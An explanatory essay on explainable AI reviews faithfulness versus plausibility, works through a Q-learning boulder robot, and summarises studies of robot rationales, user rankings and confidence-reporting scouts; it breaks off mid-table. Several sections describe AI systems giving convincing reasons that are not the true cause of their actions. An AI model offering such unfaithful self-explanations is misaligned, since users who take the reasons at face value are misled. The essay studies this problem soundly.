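# Accurate or satisfying: what users want from explanations of AI behaviour, and whether satisfaction is a fair test

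## What makes an explanation faithful, plausible or satisfying

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research on explaining to people why an AI system did what it did. A robot may display a sentence about its latest move, and a program that sorts film reviews may highlight the words that most influenced its classification. A language model can produce a self-explanation, its own account of why it gave an answer.

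How to judge these explanations is an open question. One approach is to check an explanation against the process that produced the behaviour. Another is to ask the people who receive it whether it is good enough. Neither is obviously right, because users see the behaviour and the explanation but not the process behind the behaviour. If a robot swerves and gives a boulder as the reason, and there is a boulder, the explanation looks correct, but it would look just as correct if the robot had swerved for some other reason. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly either, so they use indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and may not capture the same thing.

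### The main terms

The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility used throughout this literature comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. Both terms were already in use, but according to them, many authors conflated the two or didn't make clear which one they were measuring. Faithfulness is also called causal fidelity, a more concrete term for the degree to which an explanation identifies what actually produced the behaviour.

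Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the program's real reasoning. A convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst possible outcome here, since the judge has no reason to look further. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) argues that users, technical or not, like the judge, assume an AI explanation is truthful, much as they do when another person explains a decision. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

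Researchers still often judge explanation methods by plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 that included a quantitative test, 68 used plausibility, making it the most common criterion. Researchers often measure it without consulting users, by computing how much the words or image regions that a method highlights overlap with those that human annotators marked.

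Satisfaction is a user's report that an explanation is good enough. Researchers measure it with ratings or rankings, sometimes using a questionnaire such as the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. It overlaps with plausibility, but a user can believe an explanation and still find it not detailed enough to be useful.

Understanding is harder to define. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) ties it to prediction. It argues that an explanation succeeds when the picture a person forms of the system is not contradicted as they see more of its behaviour. An explanation can fail this test even when the person feels that they understand the system.

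### A robot that moves right

An example helps to keep these apart. A robot has to cross a field of boulders to fetch food, and on each turn it can move up, down, left or right, or stand still. All the numbers that follow are invented. The robot learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which it keeps a value for every move in every situation. In training it sometimes tries other moves, but afterwards it always takes the one with the highest value. After each training move it corrects a single entry:

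Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation (the robot's position and the layout of the boulders) and a is the move it has just made. Q(s, a) is its current estimate of the reward that will follow from that move in that situation. The immediate reward is r. The move takes the robot to a new situation, s′, and the "max" term is the highest value among the five moves a′ available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the old estimate. The bracket is the gap between the robot's old estimate and what it has just found.

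In this example, moving right from a certain spot has a value of 4.0, with α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9. The robot moves right, receives no immediate reward, and arrives at a place where the best move is worth 6.0. The term in brackets is 0 + 0.9 × 6.0 − 4.0 = 1.4. Adding half of that to the old value gives 4.7. Training then stops, and the values at the first spot are 3.1 for up, 0.8 for down, 1.9 for left, 4.7 for right and 2.6 for standing still. There is a boulder two squares ahead, and the robot moves right, the move with the highest value.

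An explanation policy is a fixed rule for what a system tells people about its actions. It is separate from the rule by which the system acts, so copies of the same robot can make the same move and display quite different things. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) compared three such policies. In this example, they would produce roughly the following.

| Explanation policy | What the robot displays |
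|---|---|
| Rationalising: the reason a person might have given for the same action | "There's a boulder ahead, so I'm going round it." |
| Action-declaring: the action, without a reason | "I will move right." |
| Number-reporting: the internal quantities | up 3.1, down 0.8, left 1.9, right 4.7, stand still 2.6 |

Nobody would doubt the sentence "I will move right", but it gives no cause, so it can't be faithful or unfaithful. The five numbers are the real ones. They are amounts of expected reward, such as 4.7, rather than statements of confidence. A robot with a confidence-reporting policy would instead state how likely it thinks it is to be right, for instance "I am 80 per cent sure that right is best". The rationale about the boulder may be false, although it is the only one of the three that sounds like an answer to "why?".

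### Taking the boulder away

The way to test an explanation is to intervene on the cause it gives. If the robot made its move because of the boulder, it should do something else once the boulder is gone.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe intervention as the standard check on explanations of large neural networks for most of the field's short history. Researchers change a state inside the network and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. In their example, from a study by other researchers, a Claude model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature for "Texas" appeared to become active on the way to "Austin". The researchers suppressed it and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". The check could have refuted the explanation but did not.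 It also took a great deal of human work for each prompt, so researchers keep looking for checks that take less work.

An experimenter can test this easily with the robot by removing the boulder. The value of moving up rises from 3.1 to 3.9 because the way ahead is now clear, but the value of moving right stays at 4.7, so the robot still moves right. The boulder affected the robot's values but did not decide the move, so mentioning it would only partly answer someone who asked "why not up?"

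A single removal proves little, so suppose the experimenter makes ten altered versions of the map. Five remove the boulder and move other boulders that are further away. On these maps, the rationale implies that the robot should no longer move right. The other five keep the boulder and move only the distant ones, so the rationale implies that the robot should still move right. The robot moves right on four of the five maps without the boulder, so the rationale holds on only one of them. It also moves right on four of the five maps with the boulder, so the rationale holds on four of those.

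Fidelity = changes with the implied result ÷ all changes = (1 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.5

A robot that moved right on every map would also score 0.5, whether it gave this rationale or an irrelevant one about the weather. It is therefore better to report the two halves separately: one in five when the boulder is removed, and four in five when it stays. Jacovi and Goldberg describe tests on text that use the same logic, which they call erasure. Researchers delete the words that an explanation ranks as most relevant and expect the model's decision to change, or delete the least relevant words and expect it to stay the same.

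The test is only fair on maps that the robot encountered in training. The robot looks its values up in a table, and a map without the boulder is a different situation with its own five entries. If that map never came up in training, those entries still hold the designer's starting values, and the resulting move is no evidence about boulders. More generally, Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation method to be unfaithful on some input, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They would rather researchers measure how faithful a method is, for particular tasks or kinds of input, than collect counterexamples.

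### Where the numbers come from

The five values pass the test that the rationale fails, because changing them changes the move. Anyone can also check that 4.7 is the largest. But the values don't explain why moving right has a value of 4.7 and moving up only 3.1. Ehsan and colleagues mention "the action had the highest Q value given this state" as one possible explanation from a Q-learning agent. That statement is true of every move this robot will make, so without the numbers it comes close to a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but adds no information.

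Šekrst and Geld make a related point about natural language autoencoders, a recent method in which one network turns a model's internal state into English and another turns the English back into a state. Recovering the original state shows that the English held enough information to identify it, but doesn't show that the English correctly describes what the state does. Likewise, the robot's five values are enough to identify the move, but a person who has them still doesn't know the reason for it.

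For the reason one has to go back to training. Moving right is worth 4.7 because the next square leads to something worth 6.0, and that in turn is because the designers once put a bonus on a tile in the right-hand column, to get early versions of the robot to explore, and forgot to take it out. If they retrain the robot without the bonus, the best move from the next square is worth only 3.0, and the value of moving right settles at 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7. (The other four values, let us assume, never depended on the tile.)

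| Move | As trained, boulder ahead | As trained, boulder removed | Retrained without the bonus, boulder ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Left | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Right | 4.7 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Stand still | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Robot's choice | Right | Right | Up |

Without the bonus, the robot heads up, towards the boulder it was supposedly avoiding. A fuller causal answer would therefore be something like "in training, this robot collected a bonus in the right-hand column", which none of the three policies produces. The bonus also explains why the robot did not move right on two of the ten maps, if a shifted boulder happened to block the way to the tile on both. In that case, even the rationale's one success on the maps without the boulder was luck.

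### Whether a reader can predict the next move

An experimenter can run all of these tests without showing the explanation to anyone, but simulatability has to be tested with people. It is how well someone who has read the explanation can predict what the system will do on new or altered inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg credit the basic procedure, forward simulation, to Doshi-Velez and Kim. In it, people see the input and the explanation but have no access to the model, and they predict its decision.

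On the same ten maps, a reader who believes the rationale expects the robot to go right only when the boulder is there, and is correct on five. A reader who ignores the rationale and answers "right" every time is correct on eight, and one who knows about the tile is correct on all ten. The rationale has therefore left its reader worse off than no explanation would have, but nobody could tell without a comparison group that received none. The reader of the five numbers has a different problem, because those numbers apply to one map and the next map has others.

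Jacovi and Goldberg list forward simulation, in which readers predict what the model will do, among the tests of faithfulness. They also insist that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness because, they argue, people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. The two positions are roughly compatible, since the readers only predict and never rate the explanation. But a good prediction may depend more on what readers already know about robots and boulders than on anything they have read.

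Two years later, Jacovi and Goldberg co-wrote, with others, *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, which treats faithfulness as useful to a successful explanation but not necessary. On this view, success depends on how the reader comes to understand the system. If an explanation leaves out part of the causal story, the reader may fill the gap with a wrong guess. Jacovi and colleagues propose giving the full causal story and letting people try altered cases for themselves. For example, someone who thinks a robot turns right to avoid boulders can start revising that belief once they see it turn right on a clear field.

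An explanation can also be useful without being at all faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the explanations that look better, so they do better at their task and come closer to calibrated trust, which means relying on a system only when it is right. Yet the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

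### People who explain their own choices

Robots that rationalise their behaviour resemble people in doing so. Ehsan and colleagues start from the observation that people are not always conscious of why they act as they do, that they come up with plausible reasons when pressed, and that listeners accept these reasons as some insight into another mind.

The classic evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everybody denied its influence when asked. In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such word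 pairs, the target answers doubled from 10 to 20 per cent. The students explained their answers by saying that Tide is the best-known brand or that their mother uses it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their behaviour often rely on a theory of what would plausibly cause it rather than a memory of what did. Such explanations are true when the real cause is also noticeable and plausible, just as the robot's rationale would be true if a boulder really had determined its move.

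Nisbett and Wilson admit that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that the stocking study concerns the causes of a decision, whereas introspection is about the deciding itself. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) poses a stronger, experimental challenge. Participants chose between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had influenced them. The reported weights correlated well with the weights that the researchers recovered from the choices, with average correlations between 0.57 and 0.86 across three studies. Observers who saw the same choices and were paid for accuracy estimated the weights less well than the people who had made the choices. At least for choices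 of this sort, people seem to know something about their own reasons that an onlooker does not. The network that wrote the rationales for Ehsan and colleagues had no such advantage. It received the map before the move, the move, and the map after it, but not the learned values, so its information was roughly equivalent to the observers'.

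## Studies in which robots act identically and explain differently

The rationalising, action-declaring and number-reporting robots come from a 2017 preprint that began this line of research. Ehsan and colleagues, most of them at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted robots to explain themselves to people who know nothing about AI. An exact account of a robot's calculations would mean little to such people, so the researchers proposed rationalisations, which they say need not represent the algorithm's decision process. A rationalisation only has to give some insight into what the robot is doing, and anyone who needs a more accurate explanation may also need another method.

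Ehsan and various co-authors published two more studies, in 2019 and 2021, and a revised version of the second in 2024. In all of them, participants see the same actions with different explanations, so if they prefer one robot, it can't be because that robot played better.

### Turning players' speech into a robot's reasons

The 2017 study uses the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river, jumping from log to log. The researchers chose it partly because agents that learn by trial and error do not learn to play it the way people do. This difference makes the game a good test of explanations for non-experts, but it also makes a human player's reason for a move less likely to be the agent's reason.

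Ehsan and colleagues collected reasons by asking 12 people on three continents to think aloud while playing. The players then matched their transcribed remarks to particular moves, which gave 225 pairs of a move and a reason. The researchers needed a way to grade a network's output, and a new sentence can suit a situation without matching anything a player said. So instead of training a network directly on the remarks, they wrote a grammar, a set of rules that produces sentences like the players' and determines which kind of sentence belongs to which situation.

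They then used the grammar to write a sentence for every possible combination of map, move and resulting map. They held back a fifth of the examples under each rule for testing and copied the rest until every rule had 1,000. To stop the network from memorising the maps, they blanked out 30 per cent of the rows in each.

The network is an encoder-decoder, a design then common in machine translation. The encoder condenses the coded maps and the move into a list of numbers, and the decoder turns that list into an English sentence, word by word.

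The researchers marked each sentence by using BLEU, a standard measure of overlap between texts, to find the most similar sentence that the grammar could have produced. They counted a sentence as correct if its closest match came from the same rule as the test example, and discarded it if the overlap was below 0.7. For comparison, they scored a program that always used the most common rule on the map and one that picked a sentence at random.

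| Share of the map filled with cars and logs | Network | Most common rule | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | 0.777 | 0.168 | 0.00 |
| 50 per cent | 0.687 | 0.204 | 0.00 |
| 75 per cent | 0.80 | 0.178 | 0.00 |

The network clearly learned something. A score of 0.80 means that in four cases out of five it produced the kind of remark that the grammar assigns to the situation. But the score does not measure causal fidelity, or whether the remark gives the real cause of the agent's move, because the researchers neither gave the network the agent's learned values nor used them to score its output. A sentence about avoiding a car could therefore count as correct whenever the grammar calls for one, even if the agent would have made the same move on an empty road.

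### Fifty-three people rank three robots

In the second half of the study, Ehsan and colleagues presented the game as a survival story. Participants imagined that they had to stay inside a protective dome and rely on robots to bring them food across a field of boulders. Three robots, which participants knew as Robots A, B and C, made identical moves. The rationalising robot displayed sentences from the network, for example that it was among the boulders, could not get through and needed to wait for a break. Another robot displayed only the action, and the third displayed only the numbers.

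The 53 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They were aged 22 to 64, with an average age of 34. Of these, 21 per cent were women and 91 per cent lived in the United States. Each participant watched six videos in one of 12 orders. The robots succeeded in three of the videos and failed in the other three. Participants then ranked the robots by how satisfied they were with what each had displayed, and explained their ranking in their own words.

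The rationalising robot received the most first places, the action-declaring robot the most second places and the number-reporting robot the most third places. To check that this was not chance, the researchers used a Friedman test, which measures whether people's rankings agree more than random rankings would. The test statistic was 45.481 (p < 0.001). It can be converted into Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0, when the rankings have nothing in common, to 1, when everyone gives the same order:

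W = 45.481 ÷ [53 × (3 − 1)] ≈ 0.43

Participants showed a clear shared preference, but many departed from it. In pairwise comparisons, they preferred the rationalising robot to both the action-declaring robot (p = 0.0059) and the number-reporting robot (p < 0.001), and the action-declaring robot to the number-reporting robot (p < 0.001).

Participants who ranked the rationalising robot first most often said they did so because it explained itself. One wrote that its sentences let them get into the robot's mind, and another complained that the action-declaring robot had "explained almost nothing". But the network had no access to the robot's values, so any thinking its sentences revealed was that of the 12 people who had played the game.

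Other comments had little to do with explanation. One participant felt that the rationalising robot was "like a friend rather than a robot", and another found it entertaining and couldn't wait to see what it would say next. Some of those who preferred the action-declaring robot said that it was "nice and simple" or that the rationalising robot talked too much, and one would have liked a combination of the two. The researchers sorted the comments into four qualities of a satisfying rationalisation, all of which a false reason can have: explanatory power, relatability, playfulness and adequate detail.

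Ehsan and colleagues left for future work the question of how inaccurate rationalisations can become before people lose confidence in the robot or rapport with it. They suggest testing this by adding more and more error to the sentences, but their next study took up a different problem.

### A generator that sees the whole board

Two years later, in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues replaced the grammar with real speech. They also renamed "rationalization" to "rationale generation", partly because rationalising can suggest making excuses, but kept much the same definition.

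The researchers recruited 60 people to play a version of Frogger. After every move, the game paused for ten seconds and turned on the microphone so that the player could explain the move. Software transcribed each explanation at once, and players could correct the text immediately or at the end of the game. The researchers trained an encoder-decoder network on the resulting explanations of more than 2,000 moves. They did not edit the text themselves, and some transcription errors remained in the network's output, which occasionally has "law" instead of "log".

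The researchers trained two versions of the generator. The focused-view version saw only a window of 7 by 7 squares around the frog. They had found that a Q-learning agent plays the game well with a limited window, so it was natural to give the generator the same view as the agent it was meant to explain. The complete-view version saw the entire board, but they also replaced a fifth of its input squares with dummy values to help it generalise, so the two versions differed in more than their view.

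The two generators produced different explanations. For a move to the right, the focused-view explanation was that there were cars to the left and in front. The complete-view explanation was that moving towards the centre would leave more time to react to a car from either side. For a move backwards, the focused-view explanation was that the frog had to avoid falling off, while the complete-view explanation mentioned a log that would not arrive in time and the need to line up the next jumps.

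This matters for causal fidelity because nothing outside the window can influence an agent that sees only the window. A focused-view rationale can still be wrong, but it is at least based on things such an agent could have taken into account. A complete-view rationale may mention a log the agent never saw.

#### Ratings of single rationales

In the first of two experiments, 128 participants in two equal groups watched five short videos of the frog making a move. Each video came with three rationales: a sentence from the network (focused-view for one group, complete-view for the other), an "exemplary" sentence from the players' explanations that three researchers had agreed was the best for that move, and a random sentence from the same collection. Participants rated each rationale on a five-point scale for four statements: that it made them confident in the character's ability, looked human-made,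 adequately justified the action, and helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

Both kinds of generated rationale scored well above random sentences on all four statements, with an estimated difference of 1.90 (p < 0.001). Ehsan and colleagues admit that this is a low bar and mainly shows that the output was not nonsense. The exemplary sentences scored higher than the generated ones. The gap was smaller for complete-view rationales (p = 0.005), partly because participants rated the exemplary sentences lower when they appeared next to complete-view rationales, which surprised the researchers. People were probably rating the sentences against each other. If so, a rating from this kind of study measures how an explanation compares with the others shown with it, rather than a fixed amount of satisfaction.

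The written comments show that accuracy mattered to participants, as far as they could check it. One participant had very low confidence in two rationales, one random and one focused-view, because they referred to an object that was not there or put events in the wrong order. Another asked whether they would have given the same reasons themselves. Participants could compare a rationale with what was visible on the screen and with their own idea of a sensible move, but not with the process that chose the move.

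The researchers could not have made that comparison for an AI agent either, because no AI agent had chosen the moves. They took the frog's five moves from human players and fed them into the generator. Participants rated how well a sentence explained "why the agent behaved as it did", although the agent was a person. The players presumably saw the whole screen, so the complete-view generator may have had the more appropriate information for these moves. The closest thing to a record of what caused a move is what the player said straight after it, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments are a good reason not to take such reports at face value.

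#### A direct choice between the two

The second experiment showed 65 new participants the focused-view and complete-view rationales for the same moves side by side. The published counts for each question, however, add up to 63.

| Question | Preferred focused view | Preferred complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Which makes you more confident in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a companion robot that had made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
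| Which would you want from one that had done something unexpected but not wrong? | 18 | 45 |

In all three comparisons, between 71 and 76 per cent of participants chose the complete view (p < 0.001 for each). Participants didn't know how the generators worked, but they described the difference accurately. To them, the complete-view rationales seemed to reflect the "entire picture" and planning ahead, while the focused-view ones seemed to cover only the next step.

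Many of the reasons participants gave depend on the rationale being true. One participant wanted to know what the agent was planning to catch mistakes before it made them. Another said that if a robot explained the steps that led to a mistake, "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning". Neither is possible if the explanation doesn't describe the robot's actual reasoning. Someone who used a complete-view rationale to repair a robot might try to fix its long-term planning, when the robot looks only at the nearest 49 squares.

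A minority preferred the focused view for similar purposes because they thought a fault would be easier to find one step at a time. They may have been right, at least about an agent with a limited window, but the experiment didn't test this because no participant had to find a fault.

### Students of AI and people without AI training

The third study, *The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021), used the three robots of 2017 again to test whether it matters who is looking at them. The story was similar: space explorers wait in a dome for robots to fetch supplies across a field of boulders and a river of lava. This time the moves came from a trained Q-learning agent, and the number-reporting robot displayed its real action values, but the researchers didn't tell participants what the numbers were or which number belonged to which move. In the example of the robot that moves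 right, a participant would have seen only the figures 3.1, 0.8, 1.9, 4.7 and 2.6.

One group had 96 students on an undergraduate AI course who had already taken exams on reinforcement learning. The other had 53 Mechanical Turk workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. On a five-question test, the students averaged 4.73 and the workers 0.91. After watching six videos of the robots succeeding and failing, participants ranked the robots five times, without ties: by how understandable their explanations were, how confident participants were in them, how intelligent they seemed, how friendly they seemed, and how willing participants would be to give them a second chance. Participants did not rank the robots by overall satisfaction.

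The 2017 study also had 53 participants from Mechanical Turk, but the published descriptions suggest they were not the same people. Women made up 46 per cent of the later group and 21 per cent of the earlier one. Everyone in the later group was based in the United States, compared with 91 per cent of the earlier group. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024), the revised version for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, adds that all its participants were 25 or younger, whereas the average age in 2017 was 34. A few people could have taken part in both studies, but the samples as a whole must be different.

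The 2024 version gives 83 people without an AI background rather than 53, yet its statistical results, share of women and average time taken are identical to those of 2021. The results fit the smaller number better. A standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is, and its square is roughly inversely proportional to the number of participants. For the intelligence ranking, the squared standard errors of the group without an AI background are 1.7 to 1.8 times those of the 96 students. The expected ratio would be about 96 ÷ 53 = 1.8 with 53 people and about 1.2 with 83. So the analysis was probably based on 53 people in both versions.

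#### The rankings

The tests that compare the robots two at a time gave the following results.

| Ranking | Students of AI | People without an AI background |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Rationalising first, action-declaring second, number-reporting third | Number-reporting last; no significant difference between the other two (p = 0.187) |
| Confidence | Rationalising first; no significant difference between the other two (p = 0.869) | Number-reporting last; no significant difference between the other two (p = 0.362) |
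| Second chance | Rationalising first; no significant difference between the other two (p = 0.902) | Number-reporting last; no significant difference between the other two (p = 0.083) |
| Friendliness | Rationalising first, action-declaring second, number-reporting third | The same order |
| Intelligence | Rationalising first, number-reporting second, action-declaring third | No significant differences |

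The students ranked the rationalising robot first every time. In a regression analysis of both groups combined, its odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times those of the action-declaring robot, whose odds were 2.66 times those of the number-reporting robot.

The right-hand column is more surprising, because the researchers had originally developed rationales for people without an AI background. In these tests, that group significantly preferred a reason to a bare statement of the action only when ranking friendliness. But the regression tables in the appendix, which Ehsan and colleagues hardly discuss, show the group leaning towards the rationalising robot on the other rankings too. Its odds of a higher place were 2.9 times those of the action-declaring robot for understandability (p = 0.005) and 3.0 times for a second chance (p = 0.003), but only 1.9 times for confidence (p = 0.074). These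 p-values are probably too low, since the regression appears to treat each person's three placings as independent, although a robot can only come first if the others don't. Lay people probably do have some preference for reasons, but it is weaker and less certain than the students'.

This may also help explain the 2017 result, in which a similar number of crowd workers clearly preferred the rationalising robot overall. If rationales have their largest advantage in friendliness, answers to the single question about satisfaction may have depended a good deal on how friendly the robot seemed. The comments about a robot that felt like a friend would fit with that, although no study has asked the same people both questions.

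The two groups also valued the weaker explanations differently. People without an AI background liked the action-declaring robot because it confirmed that everything was in order. One of them pointed out that it never said it was going right when it had gone down. This is a modest kind of accuracy, but viewers can check it, which they can't do with the truth of a rationale. Students were less impressed, and one recognised that simple print commands triggered by each move could produce such sentences. The regression found no significant difference between the groups in how they ranked the rationalising robot. But the odds of ranking the action-declaring robot higher were twice as high among people without an AI background, and the odds of ranking the number-reporting robot higher were 2.15 times as high among students.

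### Unwarranted faith in numbers

The students found the number-reporting robot harder to understand than the action-declaring robot, but considered it more intelligent. Ehsan and colleagues call this and similar attitudes in the other group "unwarranted faith in numbers".

Many students took the numbers as a sign that an algorithm was at work. One didn't understand the robot's method but felt able to see that it was using calculations, and saw no sign that the action-declaring robot was making decisions, although both robots followed the same values. Others said that mathematics had an aura of intelligence or that exact values made the robot feel smarter. Students also expected the numbers to be useful for repairs. "Numbers are concrete and objective, language is not," wrote one, who expected to use what the course had taught to diagnose the robot.

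Some people without an AI background treated their own confusion as evidence of intelligence. "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent," one explained. Others associated numbers with precision, and words with uncertainty and subjectivity. The group as a whole did not rank the number-reporting robot above the others for intelligence, but ranked it significantly below the action-declaring robot on everything else.

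The researchers suggest that both groups relied on mental shortcuts. Students have learned to associate numbers with logic and with problems they can solve. People without that training may associate whatever is hard to follow with higher intelligence.

Oddly, the participants' misplaced trust was in the only one of the three robots that displayed the numbers that actually determined its moves. Their trust was poorly founded because most of them could not understand the numbers, and they would presumably have been just as impressed by five random ones. As the researchers point out, even labelled values would have had the limit described earlier, because they don't explain how the agent arrived at them.

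"Unwarranted" seems too harsh for some of the students, though. A few correctly worked out that each number stood for a move and that the robot chose the highest, and some of these guessed that the numbers measured expected reward. Another wrote that the number-reporting robot would be the most useful one to debug *if* they understood the numbers. That is reasonable, because someone who knows the labels can see whether a move won by a wide or narrow margin and can notice when a value changes unexpectedly. The criticism fits better where a student trusted the robot more without any idea what the numbers were.

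Ehsan and colleagues treat this as an example of an explainability pitfall, meaning "unanticipated negative downstream effects from adding AI explanations". A pitfall differs from a dark pattern, which is designed to mislead the user. The researchers had included the numbers as a baseline that they expected people to find hard to use, but participants trusted the numbers anyway. A company could produce the same effect by accident, or notice it and exploit it.

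They propose interrupting quick judgements with prompts or delays, and including robots that display faulty numbers in training, so that people learn that impressive-looking figures may be useless. A display could also combine both styles, with a rationale that unfolds to show the action values underneath. This would give students values to examine, but it wouldn't make the rationale more accurate. For example, the boulder robot could show "There's a boulder ahead, so I'm going round it" above five correct values that have little to do with the boulder.

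### What these rankings can and cannot settle

Identical behaviour is a strength of this design. In ordinary use, a robot that explains itself well may also work better, which would make it hard to separate people's opinion of the explanation from their opinion of the robot. Because these robots make the same moves and the order of the videos varies between participants, a preference for one robot must come from what it displays. The studies are good evidence that many people prefer a human-sounding reason to unlabelled numbers, and that people with an AI background see the numbers differently from people without one. It is less certain why background matters, because the researchers did not assign people to backgrounds at random, and students on a university course may differ from crowd workers in other ways, such as their general familiarity with technology.

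Which feature of the display people prefer is a harder question, because the three robots differ in several ways at once.

| Robot | Wording | Reason | Style | Relation to the real cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalising | Full sentences | Yes | Long, varied, sometimes funny | Not measured |
| Action-declaring | Short sentences | No | Plain and repetitive | Names the move, gives no cause |
| Number-reporting | None | No | Figures without labels | Shows the values that decided the move |

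No two rows of the table differ only in the last column. Unlike the action-declaring robot, the rationalising robot gives a reason, but it also has a personality. In the third study it displayed the sentence "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!", which participants enjoyed but which doesn't explain any move. The number-reporting robot is the most faithful, but it is also the only one that doesn't use words, and the researchers had removed the labels that would have made its figures readable. When it comes last, people may not care about the real cause, or they may not have been able to tell that they were looking at it.

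The 2019 comparison avoids part of this problem because both generators wrote full sentences with reasons. But the complete-view rationales were more detailed, and no agent chose the moves, so there was no real cause that either generator could describe correctly or incorrectly.

To test whether people prefer a satisfying reason to a true one, researchers would need two robots that are equally fluent, detailed and friendly, only one of which gives the real cause. The boulder robot could show one group the satisfying reason, "There's a boulder ahead, so I'm going round it", and another group the true one, "I used to get a bonus over on the right, so I still go that way". The results would still depend heavily on what participants knew. In the published studies, they had no reason to suspect that the rationalising robot's explanations might be unrelated to its decisions, and nobody asked them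 to rank the robots again once they knew.

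## Robot studies that also measured understanding, trust or decisions

Rankings measure which explanation people like, but not whether it helped anyone. Other researchers have given participants a task to do with the robot, such as deciding whether to follow its advice, predicting its next action or working out why it failed. Some also built the explanations from the robot's own model of its situation, so the explanations contained something the robot had computed.

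### A scout that states how sure it is

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, tested a confidence-reporting policy on a simulated military scout. Participants from Mechanical Turk went on three missions with the robot, each time searching eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot first scanned each building with a camera, a microphone and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, then declared it safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear. Putting it on took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal. Once inside, participants found out whether the robot was right.

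Some participants worked with a robot that was always right. Others had one whose faulty camera sometimes missed gunmen, so it declared dangerous buildings safe. The original paper gives this robot's error rate as 16.7 per cent, which would be 4 of the 24 buildings, but *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023), a later analysis of the same data, puts its accuracy at 80 per cent.

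The robots also differed in what they displayed beside the verdict. Some added nothing, some listed their sensor readings, and some stated a confidence level, such as 78 per cent. The researchers wrote the sentence templates, but the software filled them in from the robot's own decision model, a partially observable Markov decision problem (POMDP). This is a standard way of choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The robot can't see directly whether a building is safe, so it calculates a probability from its readings and displays that as its confidence:

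P(safe | readings) = P(readings | safe) P(safe) ÷ [P(readings | safe) P(safe) + P(readings | danger) P(danger)]

The left side is the probability that the building is safe, given the readings. P(safe) and P(danger) are the probabilities before the scan, and the other terms are the probabilities of getting these readings in a safe or a dangerous building.

Some invented numbers show how this helps. Suppose that gunmen are as likely to be present as absent. The robot assumes that its camera shows nobody in 95 per cent of safe buildings and in 10 per cent of dangerous ones. It also assumes that the microphone picks up hostile talk in 20 per cent of safe buildings and 70 per cent of dangerous ones. The camera now shows nobody, but the microphone picks up hostile talk:

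P(safe | readings) = (0.95 × 0.2 × 0.5) ÷ [(0.95 × 0.2 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5)] ≈ 0.73

If the robot goes by whichever state is more likely, it declares the building safe in both cases, but its confidence is 73 per cent here and would have been 96 per cent if the talk had been friendly. Wang and colleagues suggest that people could develop a rule of thumb, such as ignoring the robot whenever its confidence is below 75 per cent. Someone with that rule would put on the gear at 73 per cent without knowing that two sensors disagreed or that the camera was broken. People can therefore use a confidence figure to decide when to rely on a robot without learning why it reached its verdict. This only works if the robot tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The faulty robot did tend to be less confident when wrong, because its broken camera sometimes contradicted its working sensors.

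### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

A second paper by the same researchers, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), adds a robot that reported only the weapons sensor and the camera. It covers 202 participants, compared with 140 in the first paper, but the averages for the shared conditions are practically identical, so both papers report the same experiment. The table below shows the results for the faulty robot, with the last two rows estimated from the published averages.

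| Faulty robot | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
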